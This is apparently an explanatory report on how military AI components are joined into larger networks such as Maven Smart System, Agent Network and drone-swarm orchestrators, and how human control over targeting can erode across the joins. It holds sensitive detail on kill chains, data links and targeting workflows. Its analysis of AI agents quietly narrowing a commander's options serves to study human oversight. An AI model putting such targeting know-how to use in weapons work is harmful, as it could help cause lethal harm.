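# Combining military AI systems into larger networks: how autonomy is set and human intervention kept

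## What is a system of systems, and what changes when its parts are AI?

A system of systems is a set of systems, each able to work alone and run by its own owner, joined to do what none can do alone. In air defence, the usual military example, radars, command posts, fighter aircraft and missile batteries share one communications network. Armed forces are now putting artificial intelligence (AI) into many of these parts, for example to classify radar contacts, steer drones and recommend a weapon for each threat. Different companies often build the parts, and different units run them. Deciding how much the network may do without a person, and how a person can still step in, involves both the parts and the way they are joined.

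### Two kinds of independence

The standard definition of a system of systems comes from Mark Maier, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation in the United States. Engineers loosely define a system as a collection of components that together perform a function. By that definition, a personal computer is already a system of systems, because its disk drive and monitor are also systems. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, Maier (1998) proposed a narrower definition to pick out the cases engineers have to handle differently. Under his definition, a network must pass two tests.

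The component systems in a system of systems are developed separately and have two kinds of independence. Operational independence means that each can still do useful work for its own users if someone takes the network apart. Managerial independence means that the component systems actually do run on their own. Separate organisations acquire them, and each system continues to serve its own purposes while it belongs to the network.

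Whether something is a system of systems depends on whether its parts can work and be run independently, not on its size, complexity or geographic spread. An air-defence network aboard one warship can qualify, but one covering hundreds of square miles does not if a single authority bought and runs all of it and has removed whatever would let the parts work alone. A single missile does not qualify, however complex it is, because its motor and sensor do not work independently.

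Later reference works keep the two tests. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of an online reference for systems engineers, lists three further characteristics from Maier (geographical distribution, emergent behaviour and evolutionary development) but does not use them to decide what counts as a system of systems. It also quotes a 2019 international standard, which adds that a component system may belong to several systems of systems at once.

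Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole network that nobody can predict by studying each part alone. It can be the reason for building the network. In Maier's example, an air-defence network uses its radars selectively so that an attacker has trouble targeting any one of them, which no radar could achieve alone. Emergent behaviour can also be harmful, and SEBoK warns that it can surprise engineers even when they understand each part well.

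Maier argues that a system of systems always costs more than a single system designed for the same job, because its independent parts duplicate one another's abilities. In return, the system can keep working when its parts are cut off from one another. An air-defence network, for example, can lose its links in stages, down to an anti-aircraft gunner working alone with binoculars. The central designer also has less to design. Maier says that when the parts are highly independent, the architecture is the interfaces, meaning the standards by which the parts exchange messages.

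### What authority the centre keeps

Maier sorted systems of systems into three types by how much managerial control the centre has. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added a fourth, the acknowledged type, when describing systems in the US Department of Defense. Engineers now generally use all four.

| Type | What the centre can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Set the purpose and run the whole; component systems can work alone but normally follow the centre | An air-defence network under one military service |
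| Acknowledged | Set objectives and spend its own budget through a named manager; owners keep control of their systems, so the manager must negotiate changes | The US Ballistic Missile Defense System |
| Collaborative | Agree a purpose and standards with the members, without power to compel them | The Internet |
| Virtual | Nothing: it has no central authority and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web; a national economy |

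Dahmann and Baldwin reported that acknowledged systems of systems were becoming more common in the US Department of Defense, which needed new capabilities from existing systems that were still in use for their original purposes. According to SEBoK, real networks usually combine more than one type, and the mix can change over time.

Maier writes that builders who mistake a collaborative network for a directed one have less control over its purpose and operation than they believe, and count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that will not reliably happen. In his example of a battle-management system shared by several military services, command procedures that work inside one service may not be enough to make another service's units cooperate. The same applies to human control. A commander at the centre cannot assume they can inspect, change or halt a component system unless its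 owner has agreed to this and someone has built the means to do it.

### The military terms

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment by which a commander directs forces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which modifies those conditions as the situation develops. A commander could therefore keep all of the command and hand a good deal of the control to software. Responsibility is harder to hand over. Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), counts responsibility, authority and accountability among the things a commander has.

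The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly list six steps: find, fix (establish the location), track, target, engage and assess. In a network, different component systems carry out different steps, and there may be no single machine that does them all.

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not apply force. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* that early versions relied on intricate decision trees, and that developers have since moved from writing rules by hand to training the software on data. The paper discusses decision support separately from autonomous weapons, because a criticism of one kind of system will not always apply to another. This separation is sound for a single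 product but harder to maintain in a network where one system's recommendation is the input to a weapon.

The US defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. The term remains in dispute even within the debate over US policy, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the legal duties that depend on it need separate treatment. A level of autonomy is how much of a given function a machine performs without human action, from none to all. It can differ from one function to the next. For example, a missile battery may track aircraft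 entirely by itself but be unable to fire without a person.

A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If that person is distracted, overloaded or cut off, only the weapon with a human on the loop will fire.

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, memory and a goal, and chooses its own steps toward that goal. An orchestrator is software that turns one instruction into tasks for several systems and coordinates them. One of the scenarios that Richard and colleagues constructed has both. A planning system receives a campaign objective, assigns supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three specialised agents, and combines their answers into courses of action for the commander.

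### From network-centric warfare to CJADC2

Military interest in joining separate systems predates the current wave of AI. In 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularised the term "network-centric warfare" in an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine. They argued that forces sharing a common picture of the battle can act faster and coordinate better than forces whose ships and aircraft each rely on their own sensors. The early work was largely about moving data. Ten years later, Dahmann and Baldwin still placed the Pentagon's broader "net-centric" practices under the virtual type, describing them as support for future data sharing.

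DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to promote "mosaic warfare" in 2017. It argued that existing networks were like a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece fits only its neighbours and one missing piece leaves the picture incomplete. In a mosaic, commanders would assemble many small, cheap elements for a particular mission, then reassemble what was left after losses. DARPA wanted forces to do during a war some of the joining that engineers had spent years doing beforehand. This would require software that can propose combinations faster than a staff can.

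Joint All-Domain Command and Control extended the ambition to the whole US force. It aims to connect sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, whichever service owns them. The Pentagon later added "Combined", the military word for operations with allies, to make the present name, CJADC2. By Maier's reasoning, nobody can simply direct a network that broad, since the services buy their own systems and allies answer to their own governments. AI agents are the latest addition. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched a programme named Agent Network to use them for battle management.

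The Department of Defense's systems engineering guide for systems of systems dates from 2008. A team that began revising it with the department in 2025 considers it largely out of step with current technical literature, according to George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide*. The team also forecasts that systems of systems will dominate nearly all future mission areas.

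### An invented example: the coastal network

The following network is invented. It exists to give the general points something to stand on, and no real programme lies behind its details.

A country defends a port and the coast around it against drones and missiles. Four suppliers have each built one component system.

- The radar-track classifier takes tracks from a coastal radar (the position, height and speed of each moving object over time) and labels them: airliner, light aircraft, birds, drone, missile. Each label carries a score between 0 and 1. The air force runs the classifier, and civilian air-traffic controllers use its labels too.
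- Six camera drones work as a team. They fly out to a track, film it, and share the flying among themselves. The navy owns them and also uses them for search and rescue.
- The pairing program recommends which weapon should engage which track. Its supplier has recently rebuilt it around an AI agent, which can request film from the drones and consult other data, such as shipping records. Joint headquarters runs it, for this coast and for two others.
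- The interceptor battery fires missiles at aircraft and drones. It belongs to the army, has a small radar of its own, and can defend the port in a limited way with every link cut.

An officer in a command post sees the program's recommendations on a screen and approves or refuses each engagement, so a human is in the loop for firing. The network is an acknowledged system of systems because a joint commander has a budget for the links and a written objective for the whole, while each owner decides when to update its own part. Three of the parts clearly pass Maier's tests. The pairing program is a doubtful case because it cannot pair anything without data from a radar and a battery. It passes only because it is also used on other coasts.

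On an ordinary night, the kill chain begins when the radar picks up an object and the classifier labels it "drone" with a score of 0.7. The agent in the pairing program sends a request for video, and the camera drones select which of them will go. Their image software also identifies the object as a drone. The pairing program then recommends an interceptor, the officer approves it, the battery fires, and a camera drone films the result.

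### What AI parts change

A network like this could have existed in 1998 with conventional software. AI changes how the behaviour of its parts is determined. Engineers used to specify behaviour in rules and could check a product against them. Learned functions now replace those rules in defence systems, and existing safety standards do not address such functions, as *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence software, points out.

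The outputs of learned software are probabilistic. A classifier's label, for example, is an estimate. If its scores are well calibrated, about seven in ten of the tracks with a score of 0.7 have the right label. Such errors matter more in a chain. Suppose that the classifier, the drones' image software and the pairing program are each right 95 times in 100, and that their errors are independent. All three will then be right together about 86 times in 100 (0.95³). In practice the errors may well not be independent. If two suppliers trained their software on similar recordings, or if the pairing program relies on the classifier's score, the parts will tend to be wrong at the same time, which makes them less useful as checks on each other.

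In an agent, "probabilistic" also means that the same starting point can lead to different results. Richard and colleagues explain that the variation grows because each step an agent takes becomes the input to its next step, so a small early difference can change the whole path. In their planning scenario, two staffs give the same system the same problem and get different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake.

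Behaviour can also change over time. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draws on legal and technical definitions to contrast traditional software, which follows fixed programming, with AI systems, which may keep adapting after deployment. Not all AI systems adapt. The coastal classifier is frozen and changes only when its supplier sends an update, which may reach the air force without anyone telling the army. An agent with memory can change between updates while its version number stays the same. Richard and colleagues imagine one that maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea around it. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits both what the sensors observed and what the agent inferred from earlier observations, and cannot tell them apart.

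An agent can also decide which sensors to query and which databases to open, whereas a conventional program reads the feeds its designers connected to it. Richard and colleagues regard this choice of sources as a transfer of decision rights, because whoever selects the sources also determines what information a commander has to reason with. For example, if the agent in the pairing program sends the camera drones north, the commander will have no footage from the south. The agent's owners may also add tools or further agents after the original approval.

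AI agents also make the interfaces between parts less strictly defined, and interfaces were the one thing Maier's designer could still set centrally. An orchestrator often passes work to other agents in ordinary language, without a structured message format. Two parts can then interpret the same message differently, and a format check will not catch the difference.

It is uncertain how much of this happens in real command posts. Richard and colleagues ran no trials. They infer the effects mainly from the known properties of agents and from public documents on military testing, supplemented by about a dozen interviews. Classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems. The variation between runs is the best supported of these points because they cite measurements of it in language models, though none from military use.

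### Freedom for the parts, effects from the whole

A network may lack a property that all its parts have. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) argues that components resilient to cyberattack do not guarantee a resilient system of systems, or vice versa. Likewise, human control over each part does not guarantee human control over the network. Each product has its own owner, contract and approval, so it is natural to ask separately how much each may do without a person.

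Suppose the four owners on the coast all answer cautiously. The air force lets the classifier label tracks without review, because labels harm nobody. The navy lets the drones choose which track to film first. Headquarters lets the pairing program reorder its list of recommendations. The army gives the battery no freedom, so it fires only when the officer approves.

None of the four owners has let a machine choose a target, but together the three software systems determine which objects the officer will consider for attack and which will go unexamined. The drones fly first to the tracks with the highest scores, the program moves tracks with film up its list, and on a busy night the officer has time for only the first few entries. No owner approved this arrangement, and it isn't in any of the four contracts. Owners grant autonomy to one part at a time, but the effects of that autonomy depend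 on how all the parts work together.

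## How are separately built systems made to work together?

Even with a perfect radio connection between two systems, the receiving program may be unable to read a message or may interpret a word in it differently from the sending program. Engineers therefore divide interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange information and use it, into layers. Each layer depends on the ones below it and requires people to agree on different things.

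### From the radio link to access rights

The lowest layer is the physical link. NATO aircraft, ships and air-defence units commonly use Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network whose members take turns to transmit in fixed time slots. It carries short messages, such as the position of a tracked object, but has too little capacity for live video from a fleet of drones. In the invented coastal network, cables join the radar to the command post, but the camera drones depend on radio, which a headland can block and an enemy can jam.

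The next step is to agree on a message format, which sets the order of the items in a message and the unit of each. Without a shared format, one supplier might give height in feet and another in metres, or one might put latitude before longitude and another the reverse. These differences are easy to correct but dangerous while they go unnoticed.

Shared meaning is harder to achieve, because two systems can use the same word in the same field but treat it differently. Under NATO's definitions, "hostile" describes what operators believe a track to be and does not by itself permit anyone to fire, but a battery's software might treat it as permission. The coastal classifier has five labels, one of them "drone". If the battery accepts only "friend", "unknown" and "hostile", somebody has to write a rule that converts one list into the other. An engineer might decide that every "drone" becomes "hostile",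 which would include a fisherman's camera drone. The engineer would then have made a targeting judgement in the conversion software, probably months before the first track appears.

Many forces are adding a shared data store, from which each system takes what it needs instead of receiving separate messages from all the others. The US Army chose one in June 2026 for its new command-and-control system. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), the weapons and software company Anduril leads the work and supplies the data network together with Palantir, a data-integration company. Raft provides registries of data and services, and tools for converting data. With a shared store, it can be difficult to decide when two reports concern the same object. If the radar and a camera drone both report one intruder and the store records them separately, the officer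 sees two intruders. If one report arrives by two routes, it can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

A system that assigns tasks to another must send instructions as well as information, and the owner of the receiving system must have agreed to obey them. If the pairing program sends a request for film while the navy needs its drones for a rescue, someone must have decided beforehand which takes priority. DARPA has built software for assigning tasks across systems. Its *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes an Air Force demonstration in which a decision aid compared thousands of combinations of sensors and weapons from different services and recommended one to an air commander. After the commander chose, automated messages over Link 16 sent fighters to intercept cruise missiles.

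Access rights apply at all these layers. Military data have a classification level and often a list of nations that may see them. Networks at different classification levels usually connect through gateways, which check each message and remove anything the recipient isn't allowed to see. A gateway may pass on a track but delete the name of the sensor that produced it, because the sensor is secret. The recipient then has a position but no way to judge how reliable it is.

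### Pairs, standards and chains

If every system has a direct link to every other, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Twenty systems need up to 190 two-way links (20 × 19 / 2). With a common standard, each system needs only one adapter that converts to and from the standard, so twenty systems need 20 adapters. The standard makes little difference in a small network such as the four coastal systems, which need at most six direct links or four adapters.

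In *STITCHES*, a set of slides on a DARPA-funded project, Fortunato (2016) argues that a global standard takes enormous effort to negotiate, suits no application especially well, and is very hard to change as technology moves on. Standards also split into versions, and systems that use different versions of the same standard may still need a translator between them.

DARPA's STITCHES software connects separately built systems by converting data from the form one system uses to the form another uses. It keeps a graph of the data in different systems. Each point on the graph is a message or an item within one, such as the time as a particular tracker records it. Engineers who know a system can define its points without consulting anyone else. Each line between two points is a formula for converting one into the other, and people from both sides still have to agree on it. When someone wants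 to join two systems that have no formula between them, the software searches for a chain of existing formulas linking them, then generates and compiles the code for the whole chain.

In Fortunato's example, a tracker's clock reads 17 units behind a sensor's, and a display's clock reads 36 units behind the sensor's. Engineers have written formulas to convert times between sensor and tracker and between sensor and display, but not between tracker and display. The software derives the missing formula from the other two. It adds 17 to the tracker's time to get the sensor's time, then subtracts 36 to get the display's time, which is therefore the tracker's time minus 19.

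| Method | Needed for 20 systems | Added for a 21st | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct link for every pair | Up to 190 two-way links | Up to 20 | The number of links |
| A common standard | 20 adapters | 1 | All must agree, and agree again to any change |
| Chains of translators, as in STITCHES | At least 19 two-way links | At least 1 | An error in one link affects every chain that uses it |

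Fortunato estimated that engineers would need days to describe each version of a system, but only hours to assemble a new network from systems already described. In his tests, a message took between 0.7 and 2 milliseconds to pass from one program to another. The tests ran on a single workstation, with no network between the programs and with message authentication and run-time monitoring switched off, so they show only that translation itself can be fast.

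DARPA used STITCHES for the machine-to-machine messages in its 2020 demonstration. DARPA says that the government fully owns the software, and that users need no new hardware and no changes to the software of existing systems. It was harder to find an organisation to run it. Tim Grayson, who headed the DARPA office responsible, said that it "falls in the seams" between the Pentagon's programme offices, as Executive Gov reported. Each office looks after its own systems, and Grayson said that the end user for software that joins them did not yet fully exist. According to AFCEA, the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which works on electronic warfare, later adopted it. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating CJADC2 Interoperability Factory* describes the company's version of the same idea, a library of translators for use alongside STITCHES. The company says these translators are already verified.

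Language models may take over some of this translation. *Generative AI for Interoperability, LLM Data Conversion*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, is not about military systems, but it describes two ways to do this while a system is running. The model can either convert the data itself or write an adapter that the system can reuse. The adapter looks safer for a weapons network because engineers can read and test it before anyone relies on it, whereas a model that converts each message afresh could make a new mistake at any time.

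### Interfaces that the government owns

A reference architecture describes the parts of a system and the interfaces between them, and suppliers follow it so that their products fit together. The US Air Force owns one for autonomy, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), and uses it for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with piloted fighters. A-GRA defines how mission software, sometimes called the AI pilot, connects to an aircraft. The flight-control software that keeps the aircraft safely in the air stays separate. Smith (2026) explains in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that this separation lets the Air Force change the tactics without having to prove again that the aircraft is airworthy.

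The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports semi-autonomous test flights that paired aircraft with software from other companies. A General Atomics aircraft used software from RTX Collins, and an Anduril aircraft used software from Shield AI. The Anduril aircraft later switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a single flight. The Air Force made the technical standards public in July 2026.

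Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a page on the Air Force's portal for such architectures, claims that developers can move autonomy software between aircraft in hours instead of months. The flights support a narrower claim, that one interface works with products from several companies. Two AI pilots that use the same interface may still fly differently, so an operator who has learned what to expect from one needs to know when the other has taken over.

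Mark Maier observed that the architecture of a loosely joined network is its interfaces. Ownership of those interfaces matters commercially, because a government that owns an interface can replace a supplier's part without that supplier's permission. If the supplier owns the interface, the government has to negotiate with the supplier before replacing any part.

### What a working connection can still lose

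Suppose every link on the coast works and the radar detects a drone flying at 20 metres a second. The radar takes four seconds to complete a sweep, the classifier three to produce a label, the pairing program five to reorder its list, and the officer's screen three to refresh. After those 15 seconds the drone is 300 metres from where the radar detected it, so a camera drone sent to the displayed position may not find it.

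Software can correct for this by projecting the track forward along its course, but only if it has the time of the radar observation and the target has not turned. Some translators may record when a message arrived and discard the observation time, so the screen shows an old track as a new one. Clock errors can also misplace a track. If the correction of 19 in Fortunato's example is in seconds, omitting it would misplace this drone by 380 metres.

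The source of a judgement can also get lost between systems. Suppose the classifier labels a track "drone" and sends that label to the camera drones as a hint about what to look for. Their picture is blurred, and their image software, influenced by the hint, also reports a drone. The pairing program receives matching reports from two suppliers' products and raises the track's priority. It treats the reports as independent because the messages have no field to show that the second relied on the first.

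Information about uncertainty is usually lost where someone needed a simple answer. For example, the battery's software has no place for the classifier's scores, so an engineer sets a threshold of 0.6, above which a drone is labelled "hostile". Ten tracks with a score of 0.7 then appear as ten identical red symbols on the officer's screen. If the scores are well calibrated, about three of those labels are wrong, and the officer can't tell from the screen that these tracks are less certain than one with a score of 0.99.

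In a simplified example from Fortunato's slides, the sensor's and tracker's messages have a field for the probability of detection, but the display's message does not, so the person at the display would never see the number. A newer radar in the same slides adds a detailed signature of each target, and the old tracker can use the new radar only by ignoring the signature. Translation often connects systems of different ages by dropping whatever data the older one cannot represent.

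A designer can require every message to include the time of observation, the original source and the score, and can reject messages without them. These fields use some of the radio's limited capacity. The requirement also excludes older equipment that never recorded this information, unless someone decides what to put in the empty fields.

### Maven Smart System: one screen for many sources

Maven Smart System, the best-documented US design, puts the shared data store and the assignment of weapons on one screen. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI into intelligence work. Palantir is the system's main software integrator. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on public demonstrations, a recent book and unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command,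 which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

A computer-vision model finds a possible target in drone or satellite imagery and draws a yellow box around it. After a user selects the target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

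In Maven, people check the machine's labels, choose the weapon and give the order, but the software selects which objects to mark with a box and the sequence in which weapons appear. At least one Maven product was to reach commanders without that check. According to Tom's Hardware, an official named Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending them "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no one involved in preparing or distributing it. He added that he wanted to use it for more than targeting.

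Maven also has a layer of language models, which lets users question the data in ordinary language. Palantir's documents describe an Agent Studio that provides assistants with their own tools. Another tool lets people without programming skills build and release functions that run on a language model, so users can add parts to Maven that no central designer will have foreseen. A separate feature tracks the rules on what the US may disclose to foreign partners, offers a language-model guide to those rules and sends out approved products automatically.

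In a March 2026 memorandum, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record (a formal programme with its own budget line) by the end of September, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Feinberg presented Maven as the basis of CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors and weapons. CSIS is more cautious about how close that plan is to completion, citing an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. The auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2, that the services were duplicating one another's work, and that restrictive data rules were an obstacle.

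### Agent Network: software that looks for decisions to make

The Department of War launched Agent Network with three regional commands in June 2026. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. A Maven user, by contrast, starts by looking at a map. Palantir provides the base for Agent Network, and a newer company, Lumbra, provides software for coordinating the agents.

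The department states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promises testing but gives no results. Even if its description is accurate, it covers only the last part of the process. As on the coast, software has already narrowed the options by then, and the department does not explain in its announcement how the agents do this or whether a commander can see the options the agents discarded.

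### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator: one operator, many machines

The third design deals with moving vehicles. An earlier Pentagon programme, Replicator, set out in 2023 to field thousands of drones. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the programme struggled to combine drones from several companies in coordinated missions. In exercises, the software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate the fleets.

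In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, opened a $100 million contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor. DIU (2026) wants the software to turn an operator's speech, text or touch into instructions for machines of any make. Companies compete in rounds of increasing difficulty, and those that fail a round are eliminated.

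Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* reports that one sample order in DIU's guidance to industry is for the craft to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line. A person can say this in a few seconds, but the order does not define "threat", so the problem of shared meaning also arises between a person and a machine. The orchestrator has to decide what counts as a threat, and drones from different suppliers may each have their own definition.

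The guidance also requires the orchestrator to keep working when communications are intermittent and to show operators realistically which systems they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". For instance, if a drone has lost its connection by flying behind a hill, the screen should not show it as able to receive commands.

On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had advanced the project. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) adds that the department will publish results when the contest ends, so there is no public evidence yet of how well any entry works. According to Executive Gov, evaluators have tested entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could handle a range of vehicles. The operator still states the aim, limits and priorities and supervises the result,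 while the software chooses routes and divides the work among the vehicles.

Some of those involved want to keep language models out of that second part. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the contest, who said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials favoured the same limit for generative AI in general. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working on the whole project, whose later stages include finding targets and eventually engaging them.

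Limiting the language model to translation is sensible, but the line is hard to draw in practice. A model that converts "turn left" into a heading is translating. Converting "screen the convoy" into instructions also requires deciding how many drones go ahead, how far they go, and what they do if they meet a fishing boat. If the language model fills in those details, it is planning, even if the contract calls it translation. If separate software with fixed rules fills them in, the model stays within the limit. A buyer could check which program fills them in by looking at the messages that pass between the two.

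### Ukraine, Britain and NATO

Ukraine's Delta began with volunteers and soldiers who needed a common map, and the defence ministry now develops it. Users open it on an ordinary laptop, tablet or phone and see live drone video and reports from drones, sensors, satellites and people. The government approved Delta for the armed forces in February 2023, and in August 2025 the ministry announced that it had extended the system to all levels of the defence forces. Delta is chiefly a shared data store with tools for planning missions, and commanders still decide what to attack and with which weapon. New units can join quickly because the devices are cheap and the map is simple, but relying on so many phones also gives an enemy many ways to break into the system.

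Britain's digital targeting web is centrally planned. In 2025 the government promised more than £1 billion for the web and related work, with delivery due in 2027. It is meant to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all three services, so that an aircraft, a drone or a cyber unit could attack a target found by a ship. It has a similar aim to CJADC2 on a smaller scale. Unlike Delta, it has to work with expensive equipment that the services bought long before anyone planned the web.

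NATO has meanwhile adopted Maven, an American product. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with security approval for use on classified networks, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. NATO's commanders got a finished system sooner than they could have built one, but they depend on a company for changes to it, whereas Ukraine's ministry can change Delta itself in response to needs at the front.

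### Who owns the integration

In the United States, several offices share responsibility for joining systems together. The chief digital and AI officer oversees Maven, and the Army manages all its contracts, according to Bloomberg (2026). In the Army's own command-and-control system, Anduril leads the common data layer and integrates all the hardware and software for one division, while Lockheed Martin does so for another.

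The Pentagon wants one organisation to be responsible for uncrewed systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and with powers like those of a military service. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also set up a team named Project Agincourt to prepare the command within a year. The team's leaders issued a one-page memo on 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Under the memo, the team is to confer with Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and propose a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress passes no law, the defence secretary can delegate whatever authorities are available, according to the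 memo.

It is doubtful that this will happen on time. The president can create a command under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has drafted a rival version with narrower purchasing powers. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the command in the annual defence bill looked weak in December.

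The command would also control less of the integration than its name implies. During the preparatory phase, the services appear likely to keep most of the money and continue running most of the programmes. The mission in the memo concerns uncrewed systems and gives the command no authority over Maven's data. The command's planners want each regional command to assemble its own mix of machines, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. That suits the differences between regions such as Europe and the Pacific, but it increases the number of combinations that someone must make work. The result would be another acknowledged system of systems, in which the command at the centre has to negotiate with the owners of the parts.

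With authority so divided, one company can end up connecting the systems. Palantir is the main integrator of Maven, supplies the base for Agent Network and shares the Army's data layer. One company that knows every connection can repair a fault faster than four companies that dispute who is at fault, and users have only one interface to learn. But a force that has moved its work onto one platform may find it hard to leave. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Once the older systems and the people who ran them have gone, the force has little to fall back on if the platform fails or a contract is disputed.

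The Pentagon ran into this problem in 2026 with a smaller component. Maven's language-model functions ran on Claude, made by Anthropic, the first company to put a leading model on classified networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliges Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from the products they supply to the department. Anthropic is contesting the decision in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on another model, because each takes a lot of work to install on classified systems.

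Palantir says that its software works with any model. That may well be true of the interface, as it is for A-GRA's aircraft, but changing the model can change how a request is interpreted and which options are left off the list. Owning the interface lets a government change suppliers, though it still has to find out what else changes as a result.

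## What have armed forces gained by combining them?

Armed forces that combine their systems hope for up to four gains: more data for each decision, fewer errors, faster decisions and fewer staff. Pursuing one can reduce another. A headquarters that halves the time it spends on each target may make more mistakes, and one that adds a source of data may need more people to read it. Anyone who claims that a network works should therefore say which gain they mean.

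### How to measure each gain

An extra data source is useful only if it improves some decisions, so the number of sources connected to a screen, such as Maven's 179, does not measure the benefit. A force can test whether a new source helps by giving two groups of officers the same problems, showing the source to only one group, and comparing both groups' answers with the correct ones.

*Defense Command and Control*, the Government Accountability Office's April 2025 audit of CJADC2, gives a promising example from US Central Command. Planners there used to collect a draft plan from one group and supply information from another, then combine the two in documents and slides. After the Pentagon joined two large data systems, they could immediately see a supply problem in a plan and change the plan. Joining the systems probably does improve decisions, but the evidence is the officials' own description,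 which doesn't include how many plans changed or how they turned out.

Measuring a detector's errors takes at least two numbers, one for the real targets it misses and one for its false alarms. Counting either requires knowing the right answer. The organisers of an exercise know it, but in a war people have to investigate each strike afterwards. Experts can judge whether each plan is workable, preferably without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

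The measured time savings depend on which steps are timed. If a program produces a recommendation in ten seconds and an officer takes five minutes to check it, the decision takes five minutes and ten seconds. Measuring staff savings requires comparing the hours needed to do the same job at the same quality, including the hours of the engineers who maintain the software and the people who prepare its data.

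Each of these measures requires a comparison with the same work done without the network. Organisers of a simulation can make this comparison by running a scenario both ways. Figures from real operations are hard to interpret, even when they are correct, because armed forces cannot repeat a battle without the network.

### What a second sensor adds

Simple arithmetic shows why more data may or may not reduce errors. Suppose two sensors each detect 80% of targets and give false alarms for 5% of harmless objects. Suppose their errors are independent, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely.

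If the network raises an alert when either sensor reports a target, it misses only the 4% of targets that both sensors miss (0.2 × 0.2), so it detects 96%. False alarms rise to 9.75% of harmless objects (1 − 0.95²), because either sensor can cause one. If the network instead requires both sensors to report a target, it detects 64% of targets (0.8²) and gives false alarms for 0.25% of harmless objects (0.05²).

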